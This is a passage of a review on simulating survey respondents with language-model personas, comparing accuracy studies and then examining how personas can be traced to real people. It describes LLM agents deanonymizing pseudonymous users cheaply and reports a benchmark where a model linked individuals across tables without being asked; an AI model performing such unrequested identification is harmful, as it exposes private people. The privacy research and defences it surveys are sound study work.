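| Synthia | Gemma-3-27B | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Synthia | Phi-4-mini | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Anthology | Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Anthology | Gemma-3-27B | 0.34 | 0.49 | | |
| Short descriptions by people | | 0.35 | 0.58 | | |
| Two halves of the real sample | | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

On the food survey, Synthia and Anthology were each closer to the real answers in four of the nine combinations and tied in the other. On the AI survey, Synthia was closer in eight of nine, and its average distance from the real answers was 12 percent lower, a reduction of 0.05. Anthology's distance is 0.35 greater than the difference between two halves of the real sample, and Synthia closes about a seventh of that gap.

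The choice of writing model mattered more than the source of the stories. When Gemma rather than Llama wrote Anthology's stories, the distance from real people's answers on the AI survey rose from 0.37 to 0.49. That increase is more than twice the difference between Synthia and Anthology in the second round.

Synthia's simulated people also answered related questions less consistently than real people did. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.39 on both surveys, compared with 0.34 and 0.35 for Anthology and about 0.8 for real respondents.

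Rahimzadeh and colleagues also checked whether the simulation was less accurate for some groups than others. In each category, they subtracted the distance for the best-simulated group from the distance for the worst. For gender, this gap was 0.22 with Anthology and 0.17 with Synthia, and for income it was 0.28 and 0.25. Synthia had the smaller gap in four of five categories, but its gap of 0.17 between men and women was still almost half as large as the average distance.

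The comparison omits the simplest baseline, a plain list of each respondent's attributes. In earlier tests on the same two surveys, by Moon and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, such lists had distances between 0.18 and 0.30, well below Synthia's. One of those tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference, although the prompts and models also differed.

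### Personas and the follower network

Because Synthia's personas come from real accounts, Rahimzadeh and colleagues also know which of the users follow each other. They trained a classifier to predict from two personas whether the first user follows the second. For comparison, they gave the classifier extracts from the users' posts, cut to the same length as the personas.

On a random sample of users, the classifier correctly predicted whether one user followed another 72 percent of the time with personas, 69 percent with randomly chosen posts and 68 percent with the latest posts. In a tightly connected neighbourhood of the network, it was right 59, 54 and 55 percent of the time, respectively. About half of the tested pairs appear to have been real follows, so random guessing would be right about half the time. In the neighbourhood, the classifier with personas found 91 percent of the real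 follows, but mainly because it predicted a follow for most pairs.

A likely reason for the advantage is that a persona draws on all the posts that the pipeline kept for a user, while an extract of the same length has room for only about 20. The test shows that the personas retain something about their users' interests and social connections, but not that simulated users would choose to follow the same people. Testing that would require a simulation in which they make that choice.

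### Film reviews, purchases and answers to other surveys

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, a study from Amazon, included the cheap competitor that the Synthia test lacks. They simulated groups of Americans that share one attribute, such as being aged 30 to 49, on five surveys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the personas from one of three kinds of record:

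- the film reviews of 1,079 people
- the shopping histories of 5,027 people
- respondents' answers to a different survey.

The model also guessed each person's demographics and rated its own confidence. For each group, a program chose the 30 personas that the model was most confident belonged there. Each persona then gave a probability for every answer option, and the program averaged the 30 sets of probabilities. The competitor was a prompt with a single fact, such as "You are Male". These are the total variation distances from the real groups' answers:

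| What the model received | General Social Survey | Pew, guns | Pew, gender | Academic survey, gender | Academic survey, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.311 | 0.241 |
| "You are from USA" | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.204 |
| One attribute | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.323 | 0.204 |
| Personas the model invented | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.330 | 0.191 |
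| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.315 | 0.203 |
| Personas from shopping | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.208 |
| Personas from other surveys | 0.167–0.192 | 0.195–0.204 | 0.149–0.172 | 0.320–0.364 | 0.205–0.251 |

Personas built from real behaviour beat those built from a single attribute in only 4 of 30 comparisons. Three of those four were on the academic survey about gender, where a prompt with no information about the person did about as well. On the General Social Survey, personas built from film reviews gave answers exactly as far from the real ones as prompts with no persona did.

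Much of the problem comes from the guessed demographics. On the General Social Survey, 81 percent of the model's confident guesses were right, compared with 39 percent of its less confident ones, and a persona in the wrong group adds, for example, a man's answers to the women's total. For the personas from other surveys, Lee and colleagues had the respondents' true demographics and could group them correctly, which reduced the distance in all 12 comparisons. The personas beat the single attribute in 1 of the 12 with guessed demographics and in 6 with true ones.

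Even if the 30 personas are correctly sorted as women, they may differ from women in general in age or education. Lee and colleagues found that the more a chosen group differed from the real one on other attributes, the less accurate its answers tended to be (a correlation of 0.63). Choosing the personas with the most confident labels could make this worse, since a woman whose records make her sex obvious may not be a typical woman.

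Personas did better when they came from the survey that the researchers wanted to predict. Lee and colleagues split the 60 questions of the General Social Survey, wrote personas from one part of each respondent's answers, and simulated the rest. With 80 percent of the questions in the first part, three different splits gave these distances:

| What the model received | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Average |
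|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| Persona from the answers | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
| Persona from the answers and true demographics | **0.111** | **0.139** | **0.153** | **0.134** |

The personas did better than the baseline on all three splits when they included true demographics, but worse on all three when they did not. With 20 percent of the questions, the personas with true demographics had no advantage (0.154 against 0.153). With 80 percent, the improvement was largest for groups with few respondents in the survey.

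The study is only indirect evidence about social media personas, because none of these sources is a posting history. People are more likely to mention politics in posts than in film reviews, which could make posts more informative. But a pipeline that starts from posts still has to guess demographics in the same way.

### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues had much better material for each person. Besides the long interview, which an AI voice interviewer conducted, their participants filled in several questionnaires and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, without access to the answers it had to predict:

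| What the model received | Same answer as the participant |
|---|---|
| A paragraph that the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: the participants' own answers two weeks later* | 79.5% |

Demographic facts did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer (59.3 percent), so they gave the model almost no information about how an individual would answer. The paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no more informative. A social media biography is usually shorter than such a paragraph, so it is unlikely to do better on these questions.

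When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and when a model reduced the interview to bullet points, it fell to 68.7 percent. A summary loses little because a multiple-choice answer, unlike a reply on X, has no style. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

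The most quoted figure from the study's 2024 version is 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers. By the same calculation, simulations given only demographic facts score about 70 percent. The division is reasonable because a model can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves, but it also raises the scores of weak methods. With the current figures, always giving the most common answer would score 75 percent (59.3/79.5).

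Rich material did not help with every kind of question. In five economic games with real money, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers together. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulations chose too much like rational players who maximise their earnings. They also overstated the effects in five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with all the material.

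If a researcher already has many people's answers to a question, training a model on them is a strong alternative to prompting. After training on other participants' answers to the same questions, decision trees, a standard statistical method, reached 72.6 percent using demographics and other survey answers. An open model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers reached 75.2 percent.

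### Digital twins on questions nobody had asked before

In this literature, a *digital twin* is a simulated person built from one real individual's data. The largest public source of such data is *Twin-2K-500*, in which 2,058 Americans answered questions for an average of 2.4 hours over four rounds. The last round repeated earlier tasks, so researchers can compare the twins' accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins' accuracy is about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to people's own consistency.

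That 0.72 measures something different from the 72.8 percent of Park and colleagues, because the twins' score gives credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83, but it would score 0 if only identical answers counted.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put these twins through a much harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from news sharing to hiring algorithms, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. The twins ran on GPT-4.1:

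| What the model received | Accuracy, with credit for near misses | Correlation with the real person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given more than 500 of a person's earlier answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts, but their answers correlated more strongly with those of real people. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people with the same demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one. Twins given all the data answer 3 and 5, which is also off by one each time, but puts the two people in the right order.

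The twins' average answer to a question differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging the answers of about ten real people would be about as precise. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no persona than to those of the people they represented.

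Some of the twins' successes may come from the model's memory of published results. In a classic experiment, they showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option), but they did not in a new experiment that tested the same thing. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income and for those with moderate political views.

Peng and colleagues got similar results when they tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the temperature at 0. A 13,000-character summary worked about as well as the full 128,000 characters.

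The more recent evidence comes from the Netherlands. For *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. They gave the models information from before 2023 on 500 people and predicted what those people answered from then on. These are the results of GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the distance between simulated and real shares:

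| What the model received | Same answer as the person | Distance from the real shares |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers most similar to the question | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distance from the real shares fell by 42 percent, while the share of matching answers rose by only about five points. Part of the fall in distance comes simply from varying the prompt. Without a persona, the model gets the same prompt 500 times and gives nearly the same answer each time, so any variation among personas spreads the answers out, whether or not each answer matches the right person.

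Jia and colleagues also clustered the real people and the simulated people separately by their answers, then compared the two groupings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, nearly every combination of model and persona scored about 0, and the best scored 0.13. If a company used these personas to divide its customers into types, those types would not match the ones among its real customers.

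### Asking once for the whole distribution

All the methods so far simulate people separately and then add up their answers. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, argues that this is the wrong order if the goal is a realistic distribution of answers.

Özkan made short character descriptions from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In the usual method, the model was called separately for each of 40 characters, and each character chose one of several reactions to a situation. In the alternative, a single call asked the model for the probability of each reaction in the whole population. Across four situations with five runs each, the separate characters' choices were more concentrated. Their most popular option got 69 percent of the choices on average, while the single call gave its most popular option 36 percent. The total variation distance between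 the two methods was 0.44.

That 0.44 is a distance between two sets of model answers, because no real people had reacted to these situations. It measures how much the methods disagree, not which one is right. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of using personas against real people's answers to Pew questions. When each persona picked one answer, many options that real people had chosen received no votes. The averages came closer to the real shares when each persona gave probabilities instead.

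On World Values Survey questions, the single request reduced the total variation distance from real people's answers by 0.07 to 0.10 with three different models. Answers from the usual method had 0.40 to 0.56 times the standard deviation of real ones, but the single request overcorrected this to 1.26 to 1.37 times. An adjustment that preserves the average lowered the ratio to 1.11. Raising the temperature had no effect, because it makes each persona's answers more random without making the personas differ more from each other. Adding an invented backstory to each persona worsened the match by about 0.10.

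Özkan's program also simulates individuals, by assigning answers to the characters after the model has estimated how common each answer is. If the model estimates that 30 percent of people would complain to a shop, the program has about 30 percent of the characters complain, favouring those whose profiles make complaining likely, so the whole population needs only one model call per situation.

Özkan acknowledges that the method depends on what the model knows about the population. For a past Turkish election, the single request came within 0.05 of the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports of their vote (0.095). Özkan attributes this to recall, since the result was well known before the model's training ended. The separate characters, whose descriptions left out their party, did far worse, giving the largest party 88 percent of the vote instead of its real 42.6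 percent. For subgroups, the model's answers were less accurate than the national figure would have been.

A model that has memorized published results can't show how people would react to something new. The same objection applies to simulated individuals, but there the researcher can at least check whether personal information improves the answers. Özkan described characters through five of their values and predicted ten other attitudes. With two models, this reduced the distance from real people's answers by 0.03 to 0.04 compared with using demographic facts alone.

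### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The studies agree that personal information helps most when it is close to the question. In the study by Lee and colleagues, answers from the same survey helped but film reviews did not. In the Dutch panel, adding a person's most similar earlier answers gave a further small gain. In the study by Park and colleagues, survey answers predicted attitudes better than interviews did, but interviews were better on work, religion and well-being. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that descriptions of people's values predicted answers across countries better than their age, gender, education or nationality. A posting history is therefore likely to be most useful for the subjects its author writes about.

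Much of the disagreement over how well digital twins work comes from differences in the questions asked. Park and colleagues tested attitudes that a person's other views help predict, while Peng and colleagues tested reactions to new situations. They also calculated correlations differently. The 2024 version of the interview study correlated one person's real and simulated answers across many questions, so a model scores higher if it predicts what most people favour and oppose. Peng and colleagues correlated many people's real and simulated answers to one question, which measures only how well a model predicts differences between people. In the current interview study, simulations given demographic facts correlate at 0.73 with people's personality scores, but their average error is the same as that from assigning everyone the sample's average score.

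Scores also depend on how much real people disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this as the reason personas seem to work on some surveys and fail on others. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern, with the best results on questions where answers vary little, which a model can score well on with little knowledge of the person.

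Different answering models make different errors. Synthia's base models made the simulated people too inconsistent, while Claude Opus 5.5 made their opinions too strongly connected. Park and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 compressed the variation among people when it had only demographic facts, and that the older GPT-4o hardly did. A method that adds variety to the answers would help with Opus 5.5 but might make GPT-4o's answers worse.

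What counts as a good result depends on the population and on what a researcher already knows about it. Wang found that a regional average, calculated from survey data without a language model, predicted the averages of European countries better than simulated respondents did. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, a specialised simulation and Claude Opus 5.5, given a few real examples, were equally close to the real answers on opinion surveys (0.061 for both). On new questions, Opus 5.5 was closer (0.033 against 0.047). Models and statisticians can draw on decades of published results for European surveys, but there are usually none for a Bluesky community or a group of teenagers in one city, so the same methods could do much worse there.

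## Can a persona be traced back to a real person?

Personal details can make a simulated person more accurate, but they can also reveal who the real person is. Suppose that a pipeline has turned a user's posts into this invented persona, which contains no name:

> I'm a 26-year-old woman and I teach at a primary school in Eastmere. I ride a motorbike to work, which the children love. The council wastes our taxes, and half my colleagues shouldn't be teaching.

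Eastmere, which is also invented, has 35,000 residents. Anyone who can estimate how common each detail is can work out roughly how many residents fit:

| Detail | Share of people | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Eastmere | | 35,000 |
| Woman | 50% | 17,500 |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 12% | 2,100 |
| Teaches at a primary school | 1% | 21 |
| Rides a motorbike | 5% | 1 |

Each of these details is a *quasi-identifier*, meaning it narrows down who a person could be without naming them. The counts are rough because multiplying the shares assumes that the details are unrelated, but young women are probably more likely than other residents to teach small children and less likely to ride motorbikes.

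The last count is also only an average. Each of the other 20 teachers has a 1 in 20 chance of riding a motorbike too, so the chance that none of them does is 36 percent (0.95²⁰). With one more equally rare detail, the chance that none of them matches on both rises to 95 percent. An attacker doesn't need a register of residents for this, because schools often list their teachers online. If the woman is identified, she could lose her job over the remark about colleagues.

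In 2000, Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, sex and date of birth uniquely identify about 87 percent of the US population. Attacks that identify people from such details worked mainly on structured data. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that posts under a pseudonym remained fairly safe because a skilled investigator needed hours to identify each person. Language models now do much of that work cheaply.

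### Reading attributes out of posts

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer a person's location, occupation and income from ordinary online comments. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, on the way to work. The blogger also mentions the price of a 34D bra and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer from these details that the blogger is a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne.

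Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler, a later system of four cooperating models, extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only the X usernames of 1,384 survey participants, who had shared their accounts and demographic details. The models looked up the profiles and inferred age, gender, social class and politics with moderate to high accuracy.

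The model that writes the persona makes the same kind of inference and writes down the result. A user may have mentioned a school in one post and a motorbike in another three years later, and few readers would have seen both. The persona puts them in consecutive sentences, sometimes next to an age or income that the user never stated.

### From a description to a name

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and gave the raw transcripts to a model with web search. The model found the publication for six of them. A dissertation identifies the scientist because it has one author, and a paper with several authors narrows the candidates to a short list. Each attempt cost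 less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tested summaries instead, which are closer to personas. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and usernames. From the remaining description, a model with web search named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the share of correct names was between 25 and 52 percent.

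People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so these rates probably overestimate the risk for an average user. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses carries over better to other users, because a careful attacker who finds little evidence can decline to guess.

They also matched accounts in bulk by comparing model-written summaries of 987 LinkedIn profiles with summaries of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99 percent of the proposed matches were right, the attack found the accounts of 45.1 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for a method from before language models. A larger pool of accounts offered little protection. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the share of people found fell from 68 to 55 percent, with 90 percent of the proposed matches right.

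In a third experiment, they split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts separated by a year, then matched the two parts for a third of the users at 99 percent precision. A persona written from an abandoned account could therefore be traced to the same person's current account.

A model may also identify someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces InferLink, a benchmark in which each task contains two invented tables of ten people and exactly one person appears in both. In some tasks, the user asks only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 77 percent of these tasks and GPT-5 in 13 percent. When the user asked for people who appear in both tables, the rates were 92 and 85 percent.

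An instruction to protect privacy reduced how often Claude made unrequested links to real people from 77 to 7 percent, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 97 to 92 percent. When the user named a particular person to look for, the same instruction reduced task completion from 99 to 45 percent, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the work.

InferLink uses tables, but Ko and colleagues also tested raw text from real people. Given 40 search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, a model with web search identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Given 30 ChatGPT conversations, it identified one.

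Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a larger test in which they knew who each person was. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their own identity, and collected facts from web pages these people had linked to. A model then wrote an invented interview with each person that stated or implied about half of the facts, and human reviewers removed names. In the five best of 15 set-ups, models with web search identified 47 to 48 percent of the people.

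Three models that anyone can download named 15 to 28 percent of the people without any search, using only their training data. The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In six of the set-ups, 89 to 97 percent of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

These people have a large public footprint. Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 (3.4 percent) of the 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, although nobody knows how many others an attacker could have found.

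Chen and colleagues started with a known person's name and employer, and had an automated system collect everything it could find about each of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all correct. With GPT-4o, the system found about 70 in five minutes, and 92 percent were correct. It cost under $3 per person. GPT-4o refused to investigate 30 percent of the targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 3 percent, but took 21 minutes per person instead of the advertised ten. Someone who already suspects who is behind a persona could check it against such a profile.

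| Study | What the model received | Result | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Raw interviews | Publication found for 6 of 24 | Under $0.50 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Summaries of posts | 226 of 338 named | $1–4 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Summaries of the Anthropic interviews | 9 of 33 probably named | $1–4 |
| Ko and colleagues | Raw search histories | 10 of 40 named | – |
| Wen and Li | Model-written interviews | 47–48% of 822 named | 41–258 seconds |
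| Chen and colleagues | Name and employer | About 70 facts, 92% correct (GPT-4o) | Under $3 |

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to trace a released set of personas back to real people. The two closest tests used summaries of Hacker News users and interviews, both written by a model from facts about a real person. Personas are probably harder to trace. The Hacker News summaries were meant to preserve identifying facts, whereas the personas of Hu and colleagues are at most 100 words long, and about a quarter of the claims in a Synthia persona have no support in the posts it was based on.

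Such inventions can also lead an attacker to the wrong person. When the models in Wen and Li's test had the right name in their search results but didn't choose it, they named someone else 82 percent of the time. A stranger could then face consequences for opinions that a model had attributed to someone else.

### What Synthia's safeguards cover

Rahimzadeh and colleagues removed names and contact details from the Bluesky posts behind Synthia, replaced account identifiers with random tokens, and blurred the times of posts so that only their order remained. They also left out protected and deleted accounts. Their licence allows only research use, and they offer to remove data if privacy concerns arise.

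The random tokens work well for their purpose. With a plain *hash*, which scrambles an identifier by a fixed rule, anyone could apply the same rule to a list of Bluesky accounts and look for matches. Adding randomness prevents this. Blurring the times stops an attacker from looking up a post by the minute it appeared, but it does little to protect the personas themselves, because a life story has no timestamps.

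None of these measures changes the quasi-identifiers in the story. The name filter would not remove the motorbike or the school in Eastmere, and it might not remove the town. The posts are also public, so an attacker can compare a persona with possible source accounts. After filtering, the Bluesky pool had 650,000 users, about seven times as many as the Hacker News pool in which Lermen and colleagues found more than half of their targets.

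Synthia's published follower graph, with 2,053 people and 26,467 connections, adds information about each person that the text doesn't contain. Lermen and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers identified users across two networks from the pattern of connections alone. Bluesky's follower lists are public, so someone could in principle compare them with Synthia's graph in the same way.

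The graph also means that identifying one person can help identify others. On average, each person in it follows 13 others. Suppose an attacker has identified one user, who follows 400 accounts on Bluesky. The 13 personas connected to that user must then belong to people among those 400, rather than among all 650,000. With so few candidates, a couple of ordinary details from each life story could be enough to identify them. People follow and unfollow accounts, so the lists wouldn't match perfectly, and nobody has tested how far such an attack would get. Researchers who only need the personas' answers to survey questions could avoid this risk by releasing the text without the graph.

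### Posts that their author has deleted

A persona doesn't update when its source account changes. If the teacher from Eastmere deletes her post about her colleagues, the opinion stays in her persona and in every downloaded copy. Synthia leaves out accounts deleted before the researchers processed the data, but this can't cover later deletions. Removing a single post is harder than removing an account, because the model that wrote the persona blended the post with hundreds of others. Someone would have to generate the persona again.

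The random tokens make removal even harder. The teacher can't look up her own token, so she would have to recognise herself in the text. The researchers can find her only if they have kept the list that connects tokens to accounts, and that list would identify everyone if it leaked.

Commercial systems have the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI search tools still displayed profiles of people, including their phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. They reported this to the platforms, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

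A pipeline can limit the damage by recording which posts went into each persona, checking before each release whether those posts still exist, and rewriting any persona whose source posts are gone. Copies that other people already have stay unchanged.

### Sampled personas with and without a source person

A program that draws a persona's attributes from published totals does not base the persona on any particular person, so someone who finds a real woman like Denise, the invented shop worker from Ohio, learns nothing new about the real woman.

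A persona can be traced back to a real person if the program copies a row from a survey. The simulated Berliners of Lämmer and colleagues and the simulated voters of Argyle and colleagues are each based on a real respondent. If a survey includes only one young widowed farmer, a persona based on his row could still be traced to him, even after the row is rewritten as a life story.

To protect respondents, survey organisations usually publish age groups and large regions instead of exact ages and towns. Sampling also protects them. If a row fits 21 people in Eastmere and the survey reached only some residents, an attacker can't tell which of the 21 took part. But a colleague who knows which one took part can read the rest of that person's answers.

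Published tables can also reveal personal information. Suppose a table of Eastmere's residents by job, sex and age contains one female vet in her thirties. If another table gives the average income for the same groups, the average for her group is her income. Statistical offices call a count this low a *small cell*, and they protect it by leaving it blank, merging it with its neighbours, rounding the counts or swapping a few records between districts. Blanking one cell isn't enough if the table also prints the total. If there are nine vets and the visible cells add up to eight, the blank cell must be 1.

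A persona drawn from such a cell describes a recognisable person even though none of her records were copied. The model that writes the persona may then invent debts or a drinking problem for the vet from Eastmere, and a reader who knows her could believe these details are true.

### What a privacy proof would require

Blanking and rounding rest on guesses about what an attacker already knows. *Differential privacy* makes no such guesses. It is a mathematical guarantee that the published result would have been almost equally likely without any one person's record. For a program $M$, any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

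$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much a single record can matter. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the teacher's record as without it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 2.7 times. For a table in which each person appears in one cell, a program can reach this by adding random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ to every count. The noise is the same for large and small cells, so it affects them very differently:

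| Cell in the Eastmere table | True count | Typical error at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in their twenties | 4,200 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Women in their twenties who teach | 21 | 5% | 48% |
| Female vets in their thirties | 1 | 100% | 1,000% |

The noise hides the vet and hardly changes the number of young people, but the count of young female teachers becomes less accurate at the stricter setting. The privacy losses also add up, so ten such tables at 0.1 each can lose as much privacy as one at 1. Later steps can't weaken the guarantee, so if the tables are differentially private, a program can draw personas from them and a model can add details to them without revealing anything more from the census records.

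The US Census Bureau added noise of this kind to the main tables of its 2020 census. Most other published statistics have no formal privacy guarantee.

NVIDIA says its American personas, in *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), offer "provable privacy and compliance" and "no re-identification risk". But its documentation of the pipeline contains no proof and doesn't mention differential privacy. NVIDIA describes the statistics behind its graphical models as aggregate. If they are all published totals with protected small cells, no persona is based on a real person and the risk is probably low. This argument from how the data were made is reasonable, but a proof would need a stated value of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, or at least the size of the smallest cells the models learned from.

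The writing model could also introduce real people. It receives an invented name, a place and an occupation, and if that combination happens to match someone in its training data, it could add true facts about them. Language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, including names, addresses and phone numbers (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Privacy*). The models that named up to 28 percent of the interviewees without a search show that models can retain information about real people, but nobody seems to have checked whether it ends up in the personas.

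Chance alone will also produce matches. The American set has 970,000 different full names across 9,500 cities and more than 560 occupations, and the pipeline prompts the writing model for very specific health conditions. NVIDIA's dataset card describes any similarity to actual people as "purely coincidental", which is probably true in nearly all cases, but that wouldn't help someone whose name, town and job appear next to an illness they don't have.

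### Defences and what they cost

Masking names is the most common defence, and a weak one. Wen and Li tested several ways of changing a text on 143 of their interviews. They chose these from the interviews that at least one of 12 model set-ups had solved, so the success rates start high:

| Change to the text | Characters changed | Correct names, average of 12 set-ups | Correct names, best set-up |
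|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names, places and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Revealing passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Some details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Wen and Li write that at least one set-up still solved 85.3 percent of the interviews after masking. The best set-up alone reached that figure, so the combined share is probably higher. Someone who publishes personas should look at the last column, since an attacker will use the best model available.

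Paraphrasing, which resembles what a writing model does when it turns posts into a persona, left two thirds of these people identifiable to the best attacker. Removing revealing passages worked better. Wen and Li found these passages with a small model trained on records of successful attacks, which learned to detect combinations such as a role, a project and a time period instead of names. Replacing details with false ones worked about as well as removal, but several attacking models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make a persona a less accurate description of its source.

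Telling the attacking model to respect people's privacy lowered the average to 21.6 percent. But the attacker writes the prompt, so the publisher of a persona can't rely on that instruction. In 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

Wen and Li did not measure how much the changed texts lose for other uses. The loss depends on what the simulation is used to study. If "Eastmere" becomes "a town in the north", and the north has three million people, the table at the start of this section ends with 90 candidates instead of one. This change would hardly affect a national survey about taxes, but it removes the detail that matters most for simulating how Eastmere's residents would react to a new bus route. Deleting the motorbike would matter little for the bus route but a lot for a survey on road safety.

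Pooling users protects them further. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset of political activity on Bluesky, groups similar users and gives each group a shared persona that reflects the behaviour of all its members. One version divides 236,331 users into 25 groups, so the average persona represents about 9,450 people. Nobody can trace a persona to one member as long as it contains nothing that comes from a single member. If a model writes the persona, the pipeline therefore needs a rule, for example that a detail may appear only if at least ten members share it. Privacy researchers call data *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifiers fits at least *k* people. *K*-anonymity doesn't hide an opinion that the whole group holds, because anyone who can work out a user's group also learns that opinion.

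Group personas lose individual fidelity completely, because none of them represents one person. They can also lose population fidelity, because a persona that always gives its group's most common answer leaves out the members who would answer differently. Asking for probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces this error, but 25 personas can't reproduce the variety of 236,331 people. Smaller groups keep more of that variety but protect each member's identity less.

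The amount of text used for each persona involves the same trade-off, because posts that give the writing model more information about a person also give an attacker more. In another test by Lermen and colleagues, a model matched Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. With 90 percent of its matches correct, it found 3.1 percent of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed at least ten. The faithfulness of Synthia's personas stopped improving at about 100 posts, but additional posts can keep adding quasi-identifiers. A pipeline could therefore use 100 random posts from a longer history without making the persona's claims less accurate, although the persona would cover fewer sides of the person.

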